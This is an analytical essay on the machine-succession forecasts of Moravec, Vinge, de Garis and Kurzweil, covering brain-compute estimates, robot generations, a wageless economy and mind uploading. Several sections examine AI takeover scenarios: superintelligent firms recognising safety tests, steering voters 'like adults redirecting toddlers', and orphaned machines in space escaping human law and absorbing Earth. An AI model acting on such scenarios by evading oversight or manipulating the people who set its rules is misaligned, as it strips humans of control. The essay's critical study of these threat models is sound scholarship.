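# Robot Successors, the Singularity, the Artilect War and Human-Machine Merger: Late-Twentieth-Century Visions of Machine Supremacy

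## Four writers and the question they shared

Between 1983 and 2005, four writers published books and essays arguing that machines would become more intelligent than people within a few decades, and that people would then lose their dominant place on Earth. They were the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They agreed fairly closely about when machines would catch up but disagreed about what would happen next. Moravec expected robots to replace people through evolution and economics. Vinge expected a sudden, runaway increase in intelligence, after which nobody could predict anything. De Garis expected a war between human factions over whether to build the machines at all. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines, so neither would displace the other.

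### The writers and their books

According to Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec, born in 1948, built robots as a child and won a high-school science fair with a light-seeking robot turtle. He helped design planetary rovers for NASA while a doctoral student at Stanford, then moved to the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. He worked on getting machines to see and move, and came away impressed by how hard that is. In *The Universal Robot*, he remarked that Carnegie Mellon had two computers ranked among the world's hundred best chess players, yet robotics could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for picking up the chess pieces.

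Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. The singularity first troubled him as a problem in writing fiction. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints his 1983 complaint that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

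De Garis headed the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a research institute near Kyoto, in the 1990s. *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) described a plan to evolve circuits directly in programmable chips, using a computer imitation of natural selection, to build a brain of 75 million artificial neurons that would control a robot kitten. In the manuscript of his best-known book, *The Artilect War*, de Garis introduced himself as a pioneer of artificial brains who was "very worried" about the consequences.

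Kurzweil came to the subject from business and engineering. A symposium notice that Zero Powers (2000) posted to a mailing list under the title *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?* listed a reading machine for the blind and electronic keyboards as Kurzweil's credentials.

Their main publications run as follows.

- **January 1983.** Vinge's "First Word", a 900-word opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calls it "my first in-print fling at the Singularity".
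- **October 1988.** Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, gave his forecast at book length, with Harvard University Press.
- **June 1989.** De Garis (1989), in *What If AI Succeeds?*, asked readers of *AI Magazine* which species would dominate the planet.
- **1990.** Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines*.
- **March 1993.** Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, set out the full argument for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored.
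- **About 1999.** Moravec's *Robot* and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.
- **2005.** De Garis's *The Artilect War* and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

De Garis's book came later than the others', but his idea of a war over intelligent machines is about as old as Moravec's *Mind Children* and four years older than Vinge's NASA paper. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), an essay dated May 1989, describes two factions divided over artilects, or artificial intellects, his term for machines vastly more intelligent than people. The "Cosmists" would let the machines evolve freely, and the "Terras" (later Terrans) would stop them. De Garis expected their quarrel to reach "a planetary and military scale". Moravec had been writing about machine intelligence since the 1970s. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976) suggested that evolution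 by culture and technology might completely replace evolution by DNA.

The four knew one another's work, at least in part. Vinge took his hardware trend from Moravec's *Mind Children*, and Moravec hosted *Technological Singularity*, a version of Vinge's paper, on the website for his own book. Moravec and Kurzweil both spoke at an April 2000 Stanford conference on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Kevin Kelly describes the conference in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*. According to a blurb in the Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, the two men arrived at their 1999 books independently. Even if they did, both books relied on the same rising curve of computer power. Any agreement among the four on dates is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasters would be.

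### What they inherited

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician who helped to found computer science, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about ever faster technical progress. That progress seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. People usually attribute the remark to von Neumann, but Ulam paraphrased the conversation in one sentence, gave no date for it, and did not say which of them had used the word. He also did not mention intelligent machines in that sentence. Vinge noticed the omission and wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered the creation of minds greater than human essential to the singularity.

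That idea came from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Turing had got partway there. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes him in 1951 expecting thinking machines to outstrip people before long and eventually "to take control". Good supplied a mechanism in 1965, and it is short enough to give in full:

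1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The logic establishes the direction of change but little about its speed. Suppose the first such machine needs a time *T* to design its successor, and each later generation needs a fraction *r* of the time the previous one took. If *r* is less than 1, the endless series of generations takes a total time of *T*/(1 − *r*). With *T* at two years and *r* at one half, that is four years. If *r* equals 1, a new generation arrives every two years and there is no intelligence explosion. If *r* is greater than 1, because each improvement is harder to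 find than the last, progress slows down. Good's four steps give no value for *r*. Vinge assumed a low one when he wrote that the successors would arrive "on a still-shorter time scale", and much of the disagreement about speed is over that assumption.

Good concluded that people would have nothing left to invent after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition, as on organism.earth's page *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. Two of the four writers built their case on rejecting it. Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. De Garis thought it naive to expect docility from a machine that experiments on its own structure, and he refused to call an obedient machine an artilect.

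The third inheritance was Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on an integrated circuit was doubling every year; in 1975 he revised the period to two years. His observation describes one industry's product and is not a law of physics. The forecasters needed a broader measure, computing power per dollar. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) traced this measure back to the mechanical calculators of 1900 and found a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980. The millionfold gain works out to a doubling every two years. By his reckoning, the doubling time then shrank to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s.

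### Drawing the line to the brain

Predicting a date from the growth of computing power required a threshold. That threshold was the computing power of the human brain, which Moravec worked out most carefully.

Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. The human retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each indicating an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and refreshes them about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions to compute each signal. Multiplying the three numbers gives a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so on this reasoning its computing power is equivalent to 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.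 He expected a computer of that power to cost $1,000 sometime in the 2020s.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about one-thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a different guess would have supported a different estimate.

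The estimate moved around a good deal over the years, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounted with some candour.

| When Moravec made the forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine that would supply them | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10<sup>12</sup> | A million linked microprocessors, built with an Apollo-scale effort | In about 10 years |
| End of the 1970s | 10<sup>12</sup> | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | In about 20 years |
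| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* | 10<sup>13</sup> | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s, for *Robot* | 10<sup>14</sup> | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The early dates slipped because nobody was going to pay for an Apollo project in AI. Between the last two rows, Moravec made the target a hundred times harder by requiring ten times the computation at a tenth of the price, yet the date hardly moved. This was partly because computing costs had started to fall faster, and partly because on an exponential curve a tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by only 3.3 doublings, or five years at 18 months each. That is why people who disagreed wildly about the brain could still agree on a date to within a generation.

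Vinge reported on an August 1992 workshop at the Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, where most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than usually estimated, which could leave the machines of the day ten orders of magnitude short. Closing that gap would take another fifty years, even if computing power kept doubling every 18 months. Vinge doubted that the trend would last that long and conceded that, if the minority was right, there might never be a singularity.

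The larger gap in the method is software. Moravec's adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas; he joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec replied that AI programs had tended to improve as fast as their makers got better hardware. The economist Robin Hanson pressed him on how that would work in a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec 1998). If progress depended on the power of the typical researcher's computer, Hanson pointed out, one could speed it up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everybody else. His objection is fair because a correlation between better hardware and better programs doesn't show how much of the improvement the hardware caused.

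Vinge and de Garis expected a delay between building powerful enough hardware and making it intelligent. Vinge thought the programming would involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was well past the human level. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. De Garis counted artificial neurons instead of instructions. He expected computers to take one human generation to match the number in the brain, and researchers to take a second generation to learn how to use them.

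### Three things people could lose

"Displacement" covers three different losses in these texts, and an argument for one is often a poor argument for another.

The mildest prediction is the loss of work. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs until it caused real technological unemployment. Moravec thought that robots with human-level senses and better reasoning could take over "every essential task". The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) presented his forecast as a long and comfortable retirement for humanity, possibly from 2050.

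Losing control is different from losing work, because people could stop working and still own the machines, switch them off and make the laws. They lose control when machines make the important decisions, which is what de Garis had in mind when he asked who would be the dominant species. Moravec's robots would run the companies and do the research, then expand into space, while "meek humans would inherit the earth". Those humans would have lost their work and most of their say over the future, but they would be alive and well provided for.

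The third outcome is extinction. Vinge listed it as one possibility and added that it might not be the most frightening. De Garis imagined artilects short of materials deciding to remove the inferior species that consumed the most. He also feared that humans would slaughter each other before any machine had displaced them. In his later essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, the Terrans fear displacement and try to exterminate the Cosmists before anyone can finish an artilect.

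### Five points of comparison

The four forecasts differ on five questions, and a writer's answer to one does not settle the others.

1. **Who ends up dominant?** The candidates include machines, people who have turned themselves into machines, and whichever human faction wins. The line between the first two can blur. Moravec wrote that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or else transcended its own limits, depending on one's point of view.
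2. **By what process?** Competition in a market, a chain of self-redesign, a war and a voluntary merger could all end with machine intelligence on top. They would hurt different people along the way.
3. **How fast?** Moravec's robots improve over four generations, each about a decade long. Vinge wondered what the world would look like a month or two after the event, or a day or two.
4. **One agent or many?** Most of these scenarios contain whole populations of machines. Vinge also considered a computer network that wakes up as a single entity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave the name "singleton" to a world order with one decision-maker at the top, and it matters a great deal whether a forecast leads there.
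5. **What can people still decide?** De Garis thought humanity faced a real choice about whether to build artilects, though he doubted that it could enforce a ban in time. Vinge thought the event itself unavoidable if it was possible at all, and compared it to an avalanche: people could still choose how to set it off, without being sure which nudge was the right one.

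## Moravec: robots as humanity's evolutionary successors

Moravec predicted that machines would take humanity's place as its heirs. This requires no human decision and no attack by machines. In *Mind Children*, he pictured the human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" through the ordinary working of culture and competition. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) laid out the route step by step, and *Robot* later expanded it. The argument depends on six premises.

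1. Culture can leave its human carriers once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves.
2. Computers powerful enough for a human-level robot will exist by about 2040, and the abilities will follow the hardware.
3. Such robots will do every job better and more cheaply than people, so only politics can keep people fed.
4. Voters can keep robot firms obedient for a time, mainly by building the law into them.
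5. Some machines and some former humans will leave Earth, where the law will lose its hold on them.
6. The fastest growers among them will win out, and Earth will not be able to keep them away.

Economic forces alone put people out of work. Whether people also lose political control, and later their existence, depends on how long the law can restrain machines that keep getting more intelligent and can leave the planet.

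### The genetic takeover

In 1991, Moravec wrote that people have a biological inheritance, carried by DNA, and a cultural one, carried by example, language, books and, lately, machines. The cultural inheritance already holds far more information and changes much faster, but it still needs human bodies to learn, remember and act on it. In *Mind Children*, Moravec considered the machines' takeover complete when they can handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". Human DNA is then "out of a job", because culture passes from one generation of machines to the next.

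The phrase "genetic takeover" comes from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first living things were clay crystals that copied their own patterns. In his account, organic molecules started as useful additions to the crystals and eventually no longer needed them. In Moravec's view, culture is now replacing DNA in the same way. He described the takeover as "underway" in the subtitle of *Human Culture* (Moravec, 1989), a chapter in a volume on artificial life.

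Waring and Zachary Wood defend part of this, arguing that human inheritance is shifting from DNA to culture, partly because culture allows faster adaptation. Nautilus quotes Wood as saying that "cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast". The two acknowledge disagreement about how far humans are going through such a transition. Even if they are right, their theory concerns culture carried by people. Moravec's claim is much stronger because it requires culture to survive without them.

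The blog post *An argument against the possibility of a memetic takeover* summarises a paper that reaches the opposite conclusion. The paper uses the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a population, to argue that cultural evolution does not become independent of genetic evolution. This is reasonable to expect while people carry culture, because a custom that stops its followers from having children tends to die out. That reason no longer applies if machines carry culture instead. Whether culture could then become independent is an engineering question, because machines would have to mine, refine, generate power, make chips and repair one another without human help. If even one essential job still needed people, culture would still depend on DNA.

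### Four generations of robots

Moravec answered the engineering question with a schedule based on his estimate of the brain's computing power. He always started from the retina's 10<sup>9</sup> calculations a second, but he changed how he scaled that figure up to the whole brain. In *Mind Children* and the 1993 essay, he scaled it by number of neurons, which made the brain equivalent to about 10,000 retinas, or 10<sup>13</sup> calculations a second.

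Moravec later explained that by the time of *Robot* he had switched from neuron count to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised his estimate to 10<sup>14</sup>. *Rise of the Robots*, his 1999 article for *Scientific American*, used weight instead. The retina's processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain 1,500 grams, a ratio of 75,000, which he rounded up to reach the same 10<sup>14</sup>. All three measures assume that nervous tissue does about as much computing everywhere as it does in the eye. Nobody knew whether tissue that remembers or plans would be easier or harder for a program to imitate than tissue that detects edges.

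*Progress in Robotics* (Case, 2000), a review of *Robot*, describes a second route to the higher figure. Moravec estimated that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each holds about a byte of memory, for a total of 100 million megabytes. He had noticed that personal computers satisfied their users when they had about one megabyte of memory for every MIPS of speed. Applying the same ratio to the brain gives 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. This matches the retina figure, but the ratio was based on how slow a machine Macintosh owners would tolerate, and there is no obvious reason it should apply to brains.

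Moravec expected robots to reach this target in four generations of about a decade each. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) gave the first set of speeds below, and the 1999 article gave the second.

| Generation | Period | MIPS (1994) | MIPS (1999) | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Reptile | Seeing, handling and moving about in ordinary surroundings |
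| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Small mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | Monkey | Simulating the world and rehearsing in it |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Human | Reasoning and understanding language |

The 1993 essay gives 3,000,000 MIPS for the fourth generation, which is almost certainly an error. Moravec assumed that computing improves a thousandfold every twenty years, or about 32-fold every ten, and all the other steps in the 1994 column are roughly that size. This also shows that he derived the schedule from the hardware trend and matched an animal to each decade, so any error in the trend or in the brain estimate also affects the schedule.

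Moravec's four generations of robots would respond differently to a kitchen accident, such as repeatedly banging an elbow on a cabinet while chopping beef. With a first-generation robot, the owner has to move the job elsewhere or ask the manufacturer for new software. A second-generation robot has several ways of doing each step. Programs that register "pain" make it less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a collision, so it eventually chops with the other hand. A third-generation robot first cooks the meal many times in simulation, so the collisions happen there instead of in the kitchen. A fourth-generation robot can reason about the simulation and turn a general instruction, such as Moravec's example "make a smarter robot", into a detailed program of its own. Robots can then design their successors, which makes the takeover possible.

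Moravec expected human supervision to decrease over successive robot generations. In each generation, factory supercomputers about a hundred times as fast as the robots would do the hard learning, which the next generation would do on board. He predicted that by the 2020s control programs would have too many interacting details for human programmers to follow, so theorem-proving software would write them.

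Moravec said what would disprove his view that robots' abilities would follow their hardware. If robots had computers as powerful as a brain and still lacked some animal or human skill, brains must have an ability that computers lack. He saw no sign of such an ability. The test is fair but slow, because a missing skill might always mean that the programmers need more time.

### An economy without wages

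During the industrial revolution, machines put home workers out of work, and it took hard political bargaining to shorten hours and share the gains. Moravec thought this remedy would stop working because, with capable robots, the working day would have to shrink to practically nothing to keep everyone employed. People would crowd into services and end up amusing one another, while robots ran farming and manufacturing.

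Under that arrangement, money would stop flowing back from farms and factories to service workers. A barber today earns part of his income, directly or indirectly, from people who work on farms and in factories, and he spends it on food and goods. Once robots replace those people, he still has to buy what the robots produce, but the robots do not pay for his services, so money collects in the automated industries. In what Moravec called the ridiculous extreme, robots "fill warehouses with essential goods" that nobody can afford.

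A little accounting makes the problem exact. Treat all the robot firms as a single business, so that payments between them cancel out. Over any year:

*what people spend on robot goods = wages + dividends + taxes + money that piles up inside the firms*

If wages are zero and no money piles up, everything people spend must come back to them as dividends or tax-funded benefits. Moravec considered dividends first. Owners keep their shares even when machines have replaced every worker, so they would go on hiring tradesmen such as barbers. That would create a society of lords and tradesmen, and he doubted that a majority with votes and plenty of free time would tolerate it. James Albus, who headed the automation division at the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries.

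Moravec wanted to use the American social security system, which already moved income from workers to pensioners and would soon need a subsidy from general taxation. Congress could enlarge the subsidy with taxes on robot firms and lower the retirement age, a few years at a time, until it reached birth. When Blair questioned him about the plan, he said redistribution went against his "free-market reflexes" but that he could see no alternative.

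As evidence that people could live this way, Moravec pointed to the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers did the work he expected of robots and citizens enjoyed free health care, free education and undemanding jobs. He also thought human instincts were suited to leisure because hunter-gatherers had worked short days. The Gulf example supports the claim that people can live contentedly on unearned income, but it does not show whether they could keep control of a workforce far cleverer than themselves.

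Case agreed that most workers would become unemployable within about forty years but disagreed about which jobs would go first. *Robot* describes jobs as a triangle, with robots entering at the broad, low-paid base and pushing people up and finally out at the top. Case replied that automation was taking jobs in the middle, from skilled production workers and middle managers, and leaving those that were either too complex for a machine or too badly paid to be worth automating. This difference affects the politics more than the end point, because a society that has lost its middle may be less willing to agree on a universal pension than one in which everybody moves up together.

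In *Robot*, Moravec describes how almost all the marsupials of South America died out within a few thousand years of the Panama land bridge letting in placental mammals from the north. He argues that without the taxes, in a completely free market, robots would do the same to people. Robot firms would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, raising the price of all three beyond human reach. He holds that only government coercion prevents this, "perhaps for a long while". Joy (2000) quotes the passage at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, had been showing it to friends to see how they reacted.

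Moravec's argument depends on the price of land and energy, so the economic principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one side is better at everything does not refute it. Under that principle, people would still earn some wage by doing whatever they are least bad at, but the wage might not buy food if a robot firm can make more from a field than a farmer can.

The pension would be hard to fund if robot firms could move to avoid taxes. Moravec expected countries and smaller communities to compete for these firms, with poorer countries offering sites and raw materials at lower tax. A community that taxed too heavily would drive its firms away and "learn modesty of expectation". But if communities kept undercutting one another, the pension would shrink for everybody. In the interview with Blair, Moravec conceded that the scheme needed "a little bit of human collusion", perhaps through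 bodies like the World Bank. A pension for the whole species would therefore require nearly worldwide agreement on taxing machines, and he did not explain how governments would reach it.

### Putting the law inside the firm

Moravec forecast that robots would run whole companies by the middle of the century, and *Rise of the Robots* describes corporations with no human employees or investors. He expected law, taxes and consumer demand to shape these companies. The accounting above suggests that demand and taxes both depend on law, since people can only buy things because taxes give them an income, and firms only pay the taxes because the law makes them. As a group, the firms gain nothing from serving people, because they do the work and only get back the money they paid in tax. Each firm needs revenue from human customers to pay its own taxes, but if the taxes stopped, the firms could trade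 only with one another.

Much therefore depends on the law, and Moravec gave people several ways to enforce it. Only humans would vote. He saw little wrong with keeping superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because designers could build them to enjoy it, as evolution has done with the worker castes of social insects. Existing law lets courts fine, restrict or dissolve a corporation, and gives corporations no right to life. Voters could also pay some firms to use force against others.

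The most important control is in the software of each corporate mind, which has two parts. Powerful modules simulate the world and plan, while much simpler modules score possible outcomes as good or bad. People write the law into the scoring modules. Moravec compared this to the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws for robots, which required them to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order. Moravec's own version was far longer, perhaps the entire body of corporate law, with human rights included and weights to settle conflicts between rules. A firm built this way would have "no desire to cheat", but it might still interpret its rules creatively, so he allowed for a period of tuning.

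Police clauses oblige lawful firms to act together against a rogue firm, first by refusing to do business with it and then, if necessary, by force. Anti-trust clauses limit collusion and make an overgrown firm split into competitors. Moravec wanted many firms for safety, because a rogue is manageable only if the lawful firms together are more powerful than it is.

The weak point is in his own account of the robots. The scoring modules descend from the second generation's conditioning programs, which deliver pain and pleasure. In the same essay, he wrote that these programs would interact with each other and their surroundings too intricately to predict, so manufacturers would have to test them in simulation. That is a reasonable way to make a kitchen robot safe, but a superintelligent company is harder to test, because its most dangerous choices would come up in situations no tester had thought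 of, and a company that modelled people well enough might recognise the test.

In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Platt objected that Moravec was adding a second set of rules to catch machines that broke the first, and that the arrangement looked unstable. Moravec agreed: "It is unstable." He added that everything would depend on how people designed the machines and their laws, and that this design work would be the most important work of the twenty-first century.

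Moravec predicted that firms competing for customers would build ever more accurate models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He was writing about shopping, but the customers are also the voters who set taxes, the firms' largest expense. He never connected the two, which leaves open why voters would keep their power.

Building laws into the firms would not be enough to protect the pension. A firm that obeys the tax law perfectly can still argue, lawfully and brilliantly, for changing it. Antitrust rules would not help much either, because each firm has its own reason to want lower taxes and would not need to collude. People could forbid machines to influence politics, but somebody would have to draw the line between advertising and persuasion, and the firms would understand that line better than the people who drew it. Moravec could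 reply that firms with the right values would not want to weaken the pension. People would then depend on those values for protection, because their votes could secure only what the firms allowed.

### Leaving Earth

In Moravec's scenario, humans lose control of the machines in space, and his own safeguards help send them there. High taxes on large and dangerous plants on Earth push firms off the planet, while competition for jaded customers forces them to do research on a huge scale. Space offers sunlight, raw materials and room for risky experiments. A small "seed" colony landed on an asteroid could use local material to grow to almost any size. As long as the parent firm survives, its research division in space sends designs home and takes instructions.

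Firms do fail, however, and the law in this economy allows it. Platt records Moravec's example of a company that goes out of business and leaves its research division unsupervised in space: "The result is self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife."

Former humans make up the rest of the population. Moravec worried that a person who became an expandable robot would be very dangerous, since corporate law would not bind them. He also worried that a ban would drive people to convert in secret, leading to ugly confrontations when the authorities found them. As a compromise, he proposed letting people improve their bodies within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to leave Earth and give up the vote, their pension and police protection, but would receive a severance payment large enough to set up a homestead in space.

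Moravec called both kinds of exile "Exes". An ex-company still carries its built-in laws, but they seldom apply so far from people and taxes, and they lose importance as the company rewrites itself without voters to direct it. Ex-humans never had such laws. Both kinds redesign themselves freely and trade design tips, so their different origins eventually hardly matter.

Moravec described an ecology of Exes, which he compared to pond water under a microscope. Some Exes defend territory near the Sun or out among the comets, and others leave for the stars. Large ones absorb small ones, and sometimes split or send out colonies. Parasites evolve, many from parts of larger beings. An Ex that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", meaning that another takes over its space, its energy and any thoughts worth keeping. He expected the same fate for many humans who waited too long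 before leaving Earth. Some might negotiate good terms of absorption beforehand, like students meeting company recruiters.

No single agent rules in Moravec's scenario. He expected most conflicts to end in compromise, joint ventures or mergers, and he told Platt that robots would seldom fight because fighting wastes energy and "a third entity can eat the pieces". This is a sensible reason to expect little war between equals, but a weaker reason to think that one Ex would not gradually absorb the rest. On Earth, anti-trust law breaks up any firm that grows too large, but no one enforces it in space. Moravec thought large entities would sometimes divide, but he did not explain why they would do so often enough to keep the population diverse. Nick Bostrom later proposed a single world decision-maker as a remedy for this sort of unchecked evolution.

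### What selection would preserve

Moravec partly explained why built-in law would survive when machines in space redesign themselves. Even a superintelligence cannot foresee all the consequences of changing itself, particularly when it lives among others as complex as itself. So he expected Exes to divide their minds into a detailed design that changes often and a "constitution" of basic principles that they rarely alter and deliberately do not question. Occasionally an Ex changes its constitution slightly or borrows part of another's. The constitutions that work better spread and the worst die out along with their owners, so that constitutions become "both the DNA and the moral code" of the new world.

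Moravec was hopeful about how the Exes, the ex-companies and ex-humans, would behave. He thought that ex-companies would probably keep much of corporate law and that ex-humans would stay decent, asking "why choose to become a psychopath?" Reputation would also encourage good behavior. A human can keep up relations with about two hundred others, but an Ex could remember billions, so a cheat would find few partners over an endless life.

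This is a good argument that Exes would be honest with each other, but a much weaker one that they would treat people well. Reputation protects those who can offer something in return later, or whose friends can. People on Earth would have little that an Ex wanted apart from the planet, and an Ex could deal fairly with every other Ex while treating Earth as unclaimed land. Mistreating humans would harm an Ex only if the other Exes cared about humans.

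A stronger argument for lasting law, which Moravec did not make, is that a machine that really values the law has a reason to keep that value when it rewrites itself, because a successor without it would break the law. But this protects only values that the machine holds firmly and can copy accurately. In the rare cases where this protection fails, selection will make the resulting machines common if they grow faster than the others.

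That selection may not be strong. Darwinian evolution works best on large populations that reproduce often and pass on small differences. Moravec's Exes spread "less by reproduction than reconstruction", and some are the size of planets. *the selfish machine*, an essay on natural selection and AI, treats the growth of empires as a marginal case of selection because successful empires conquer their neighbours but don't produce offspring. Exes look much like empires. Because they would have few competitors and rarely change their constitutions, luck would matter a lot, and nobody could confidently predict which values would prevail.

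Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* makes the stronger claim that any machine able to act independently and upgrade its own design is subject to the same evolutionary laws as bacteria and animals, and concludes that people cannot expect a paradise of robot servants. This inference is hasty, because a machine can upgrade itself without having any rivals. Once rivals do compete for the same matter and energy, Moravec's conclusion requires very little evolutionary theory, only that some Exes try to expand and that nothing stops them.

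### Whether Earth could stay protected

Moravec raised the danger to Earth and suggested a remedy in one sentence, writing that the police clauses in corporate law "might be expanded in scope to support a planetary defense". Firms loyal to people would protect the planet from machines without that loyalty.

Later in the same essay, he wrote that the space frontier would develop faster than "Earth's tame economy", because it had fewer restrictions and more competition. If so, the defence would eventually fail, however large its head start. If Earth's firms began with a thousand times the capacity of all the Exes, and doubled it every two years while the Exes doubled theirs every year, the Exes would catch up in about twenty years. A millionfold head start would last about forty. These figures are invented, but the Exes would eventually catch up as long as they kept growing faster. To keep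 the planet safe, its defenders would have to grow as fast as the Exes, which would mean giving up the taxes and restrictions that made the defenders safe.

A defender can sometimes hold out against a stronger attacker if attacking would use more resources than it would gain. The solar system contains far more material than Earth, so Exes might leave the planet alone for a long time. Moravec's 1991 picture of Earth as a nature preserve, paid for from space, seems to assume this. Yet he also expected Exes to use up everything within reach. In the interview with Platt, he described them converting all the local matter into machinery for thinking as the region they occupy expands towards Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, and he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

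Moravec also did not consider preventing the Exes from emerging in the first place. Voters who could write laws into every corporate mind could presumably also require each space division to shut down when its parent firm failed, or forbid firms from sending superintelligent machines beyond the reach of the police. Such rules would be expensive and might sometimes fail, and a single orphaned colony could be enough to defeat them. But if built-in law is as effective as he claimed, it should delay the Exes much longer than he allowed.

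Moravec may have sought no such rules because he did not want to hold the Exes back for ever. *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of *Robot*, describes "tame" superintelligences that people could persuade to support them "for a while", and "wild" ones to whom the future belonged. The pension, the vote and the built-in laws were meant to make humanity's old age comfortable. He thought of the machines as humanity's children, and expected them to be interested enough in their ancestors to recreate them in simulation.

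## Whether being succeeded by machines would be a loss

Moravec expected machines to take over and thought people should be pleased about it. That second view needs its own arguments, because the takeover could happen as he predicted and still be dreadful.

The case for welcoming succession rests on four claims. The first is that the machines would be humanity's descendants, because human culture made them and they would carry it on. The second is that they would keep many human values, because people would write their first programs. The third is that a person is a pattern of activity that can move to a new body, so anyone who wished could join the machines. The fourth is that a world with more minds, or greater ones, is better. The first three claims are meant to show that people would lose little. The fourth is meant to show that the gain would be larger than the loss, even if people lost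 a lot, so it is the only one that could justify succession by machines with nothing human about them.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, began *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) with medicine. Surgeons already replaced worn-out organs, and he expected them eventually to replace every part of the brain and add new abilities along the way. People would then have turned themselves into machines, so he saw little sense in talking of "us" and "them". His answer to the title's question was yes, "but they will be our children". He used the word "mind-children" both for people who have replaced their own brains and for machines that engineers build from scratch. Only the first kind would ever have been human, so an argument that people survive the replacement does not apply to the second.

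### Moving a mind out of its brain

*After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*, describes how a robot surgeon might replace a patient's brain with a program. The patient lies awake while the surgeon rests a hand full of instruments on the exposed brain. The hand scans the top layer, and the surgeon writes a program that reproduces the layer's behaviour. While the patient presses a button, electrodes override the layer's signals with the program's. If the patient notices no difference between pressing and releasing it, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand and the old body dies. The patient, who never lost consciousness, is now in a new body.

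Patients cannot use the button to check that nothing has gone missing, because an accurate program sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue did. They will report no difference whether or not some experience has disappeared. Moravec's side can reasonably reply that if experience faded layer by layer while the patient sincerely went on describing it as vivid, people would have to be capable of enormous errors about their own minds, which is also hard to believe.

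In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) named two theories of what a person is. The "body identity" view holds that a person is the particular stuff of a human body, while the "pattern identity" view holds that a person is the pattern and process going on in that body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He compared a person to a sentence, which stays the same sentence however many books print it. The choice he offered is too narrow. Somebody could agree that the particular atoms don't matter, since bodies replace many of their atoms anyway, and still think that staying alive requires one continuously living brain.

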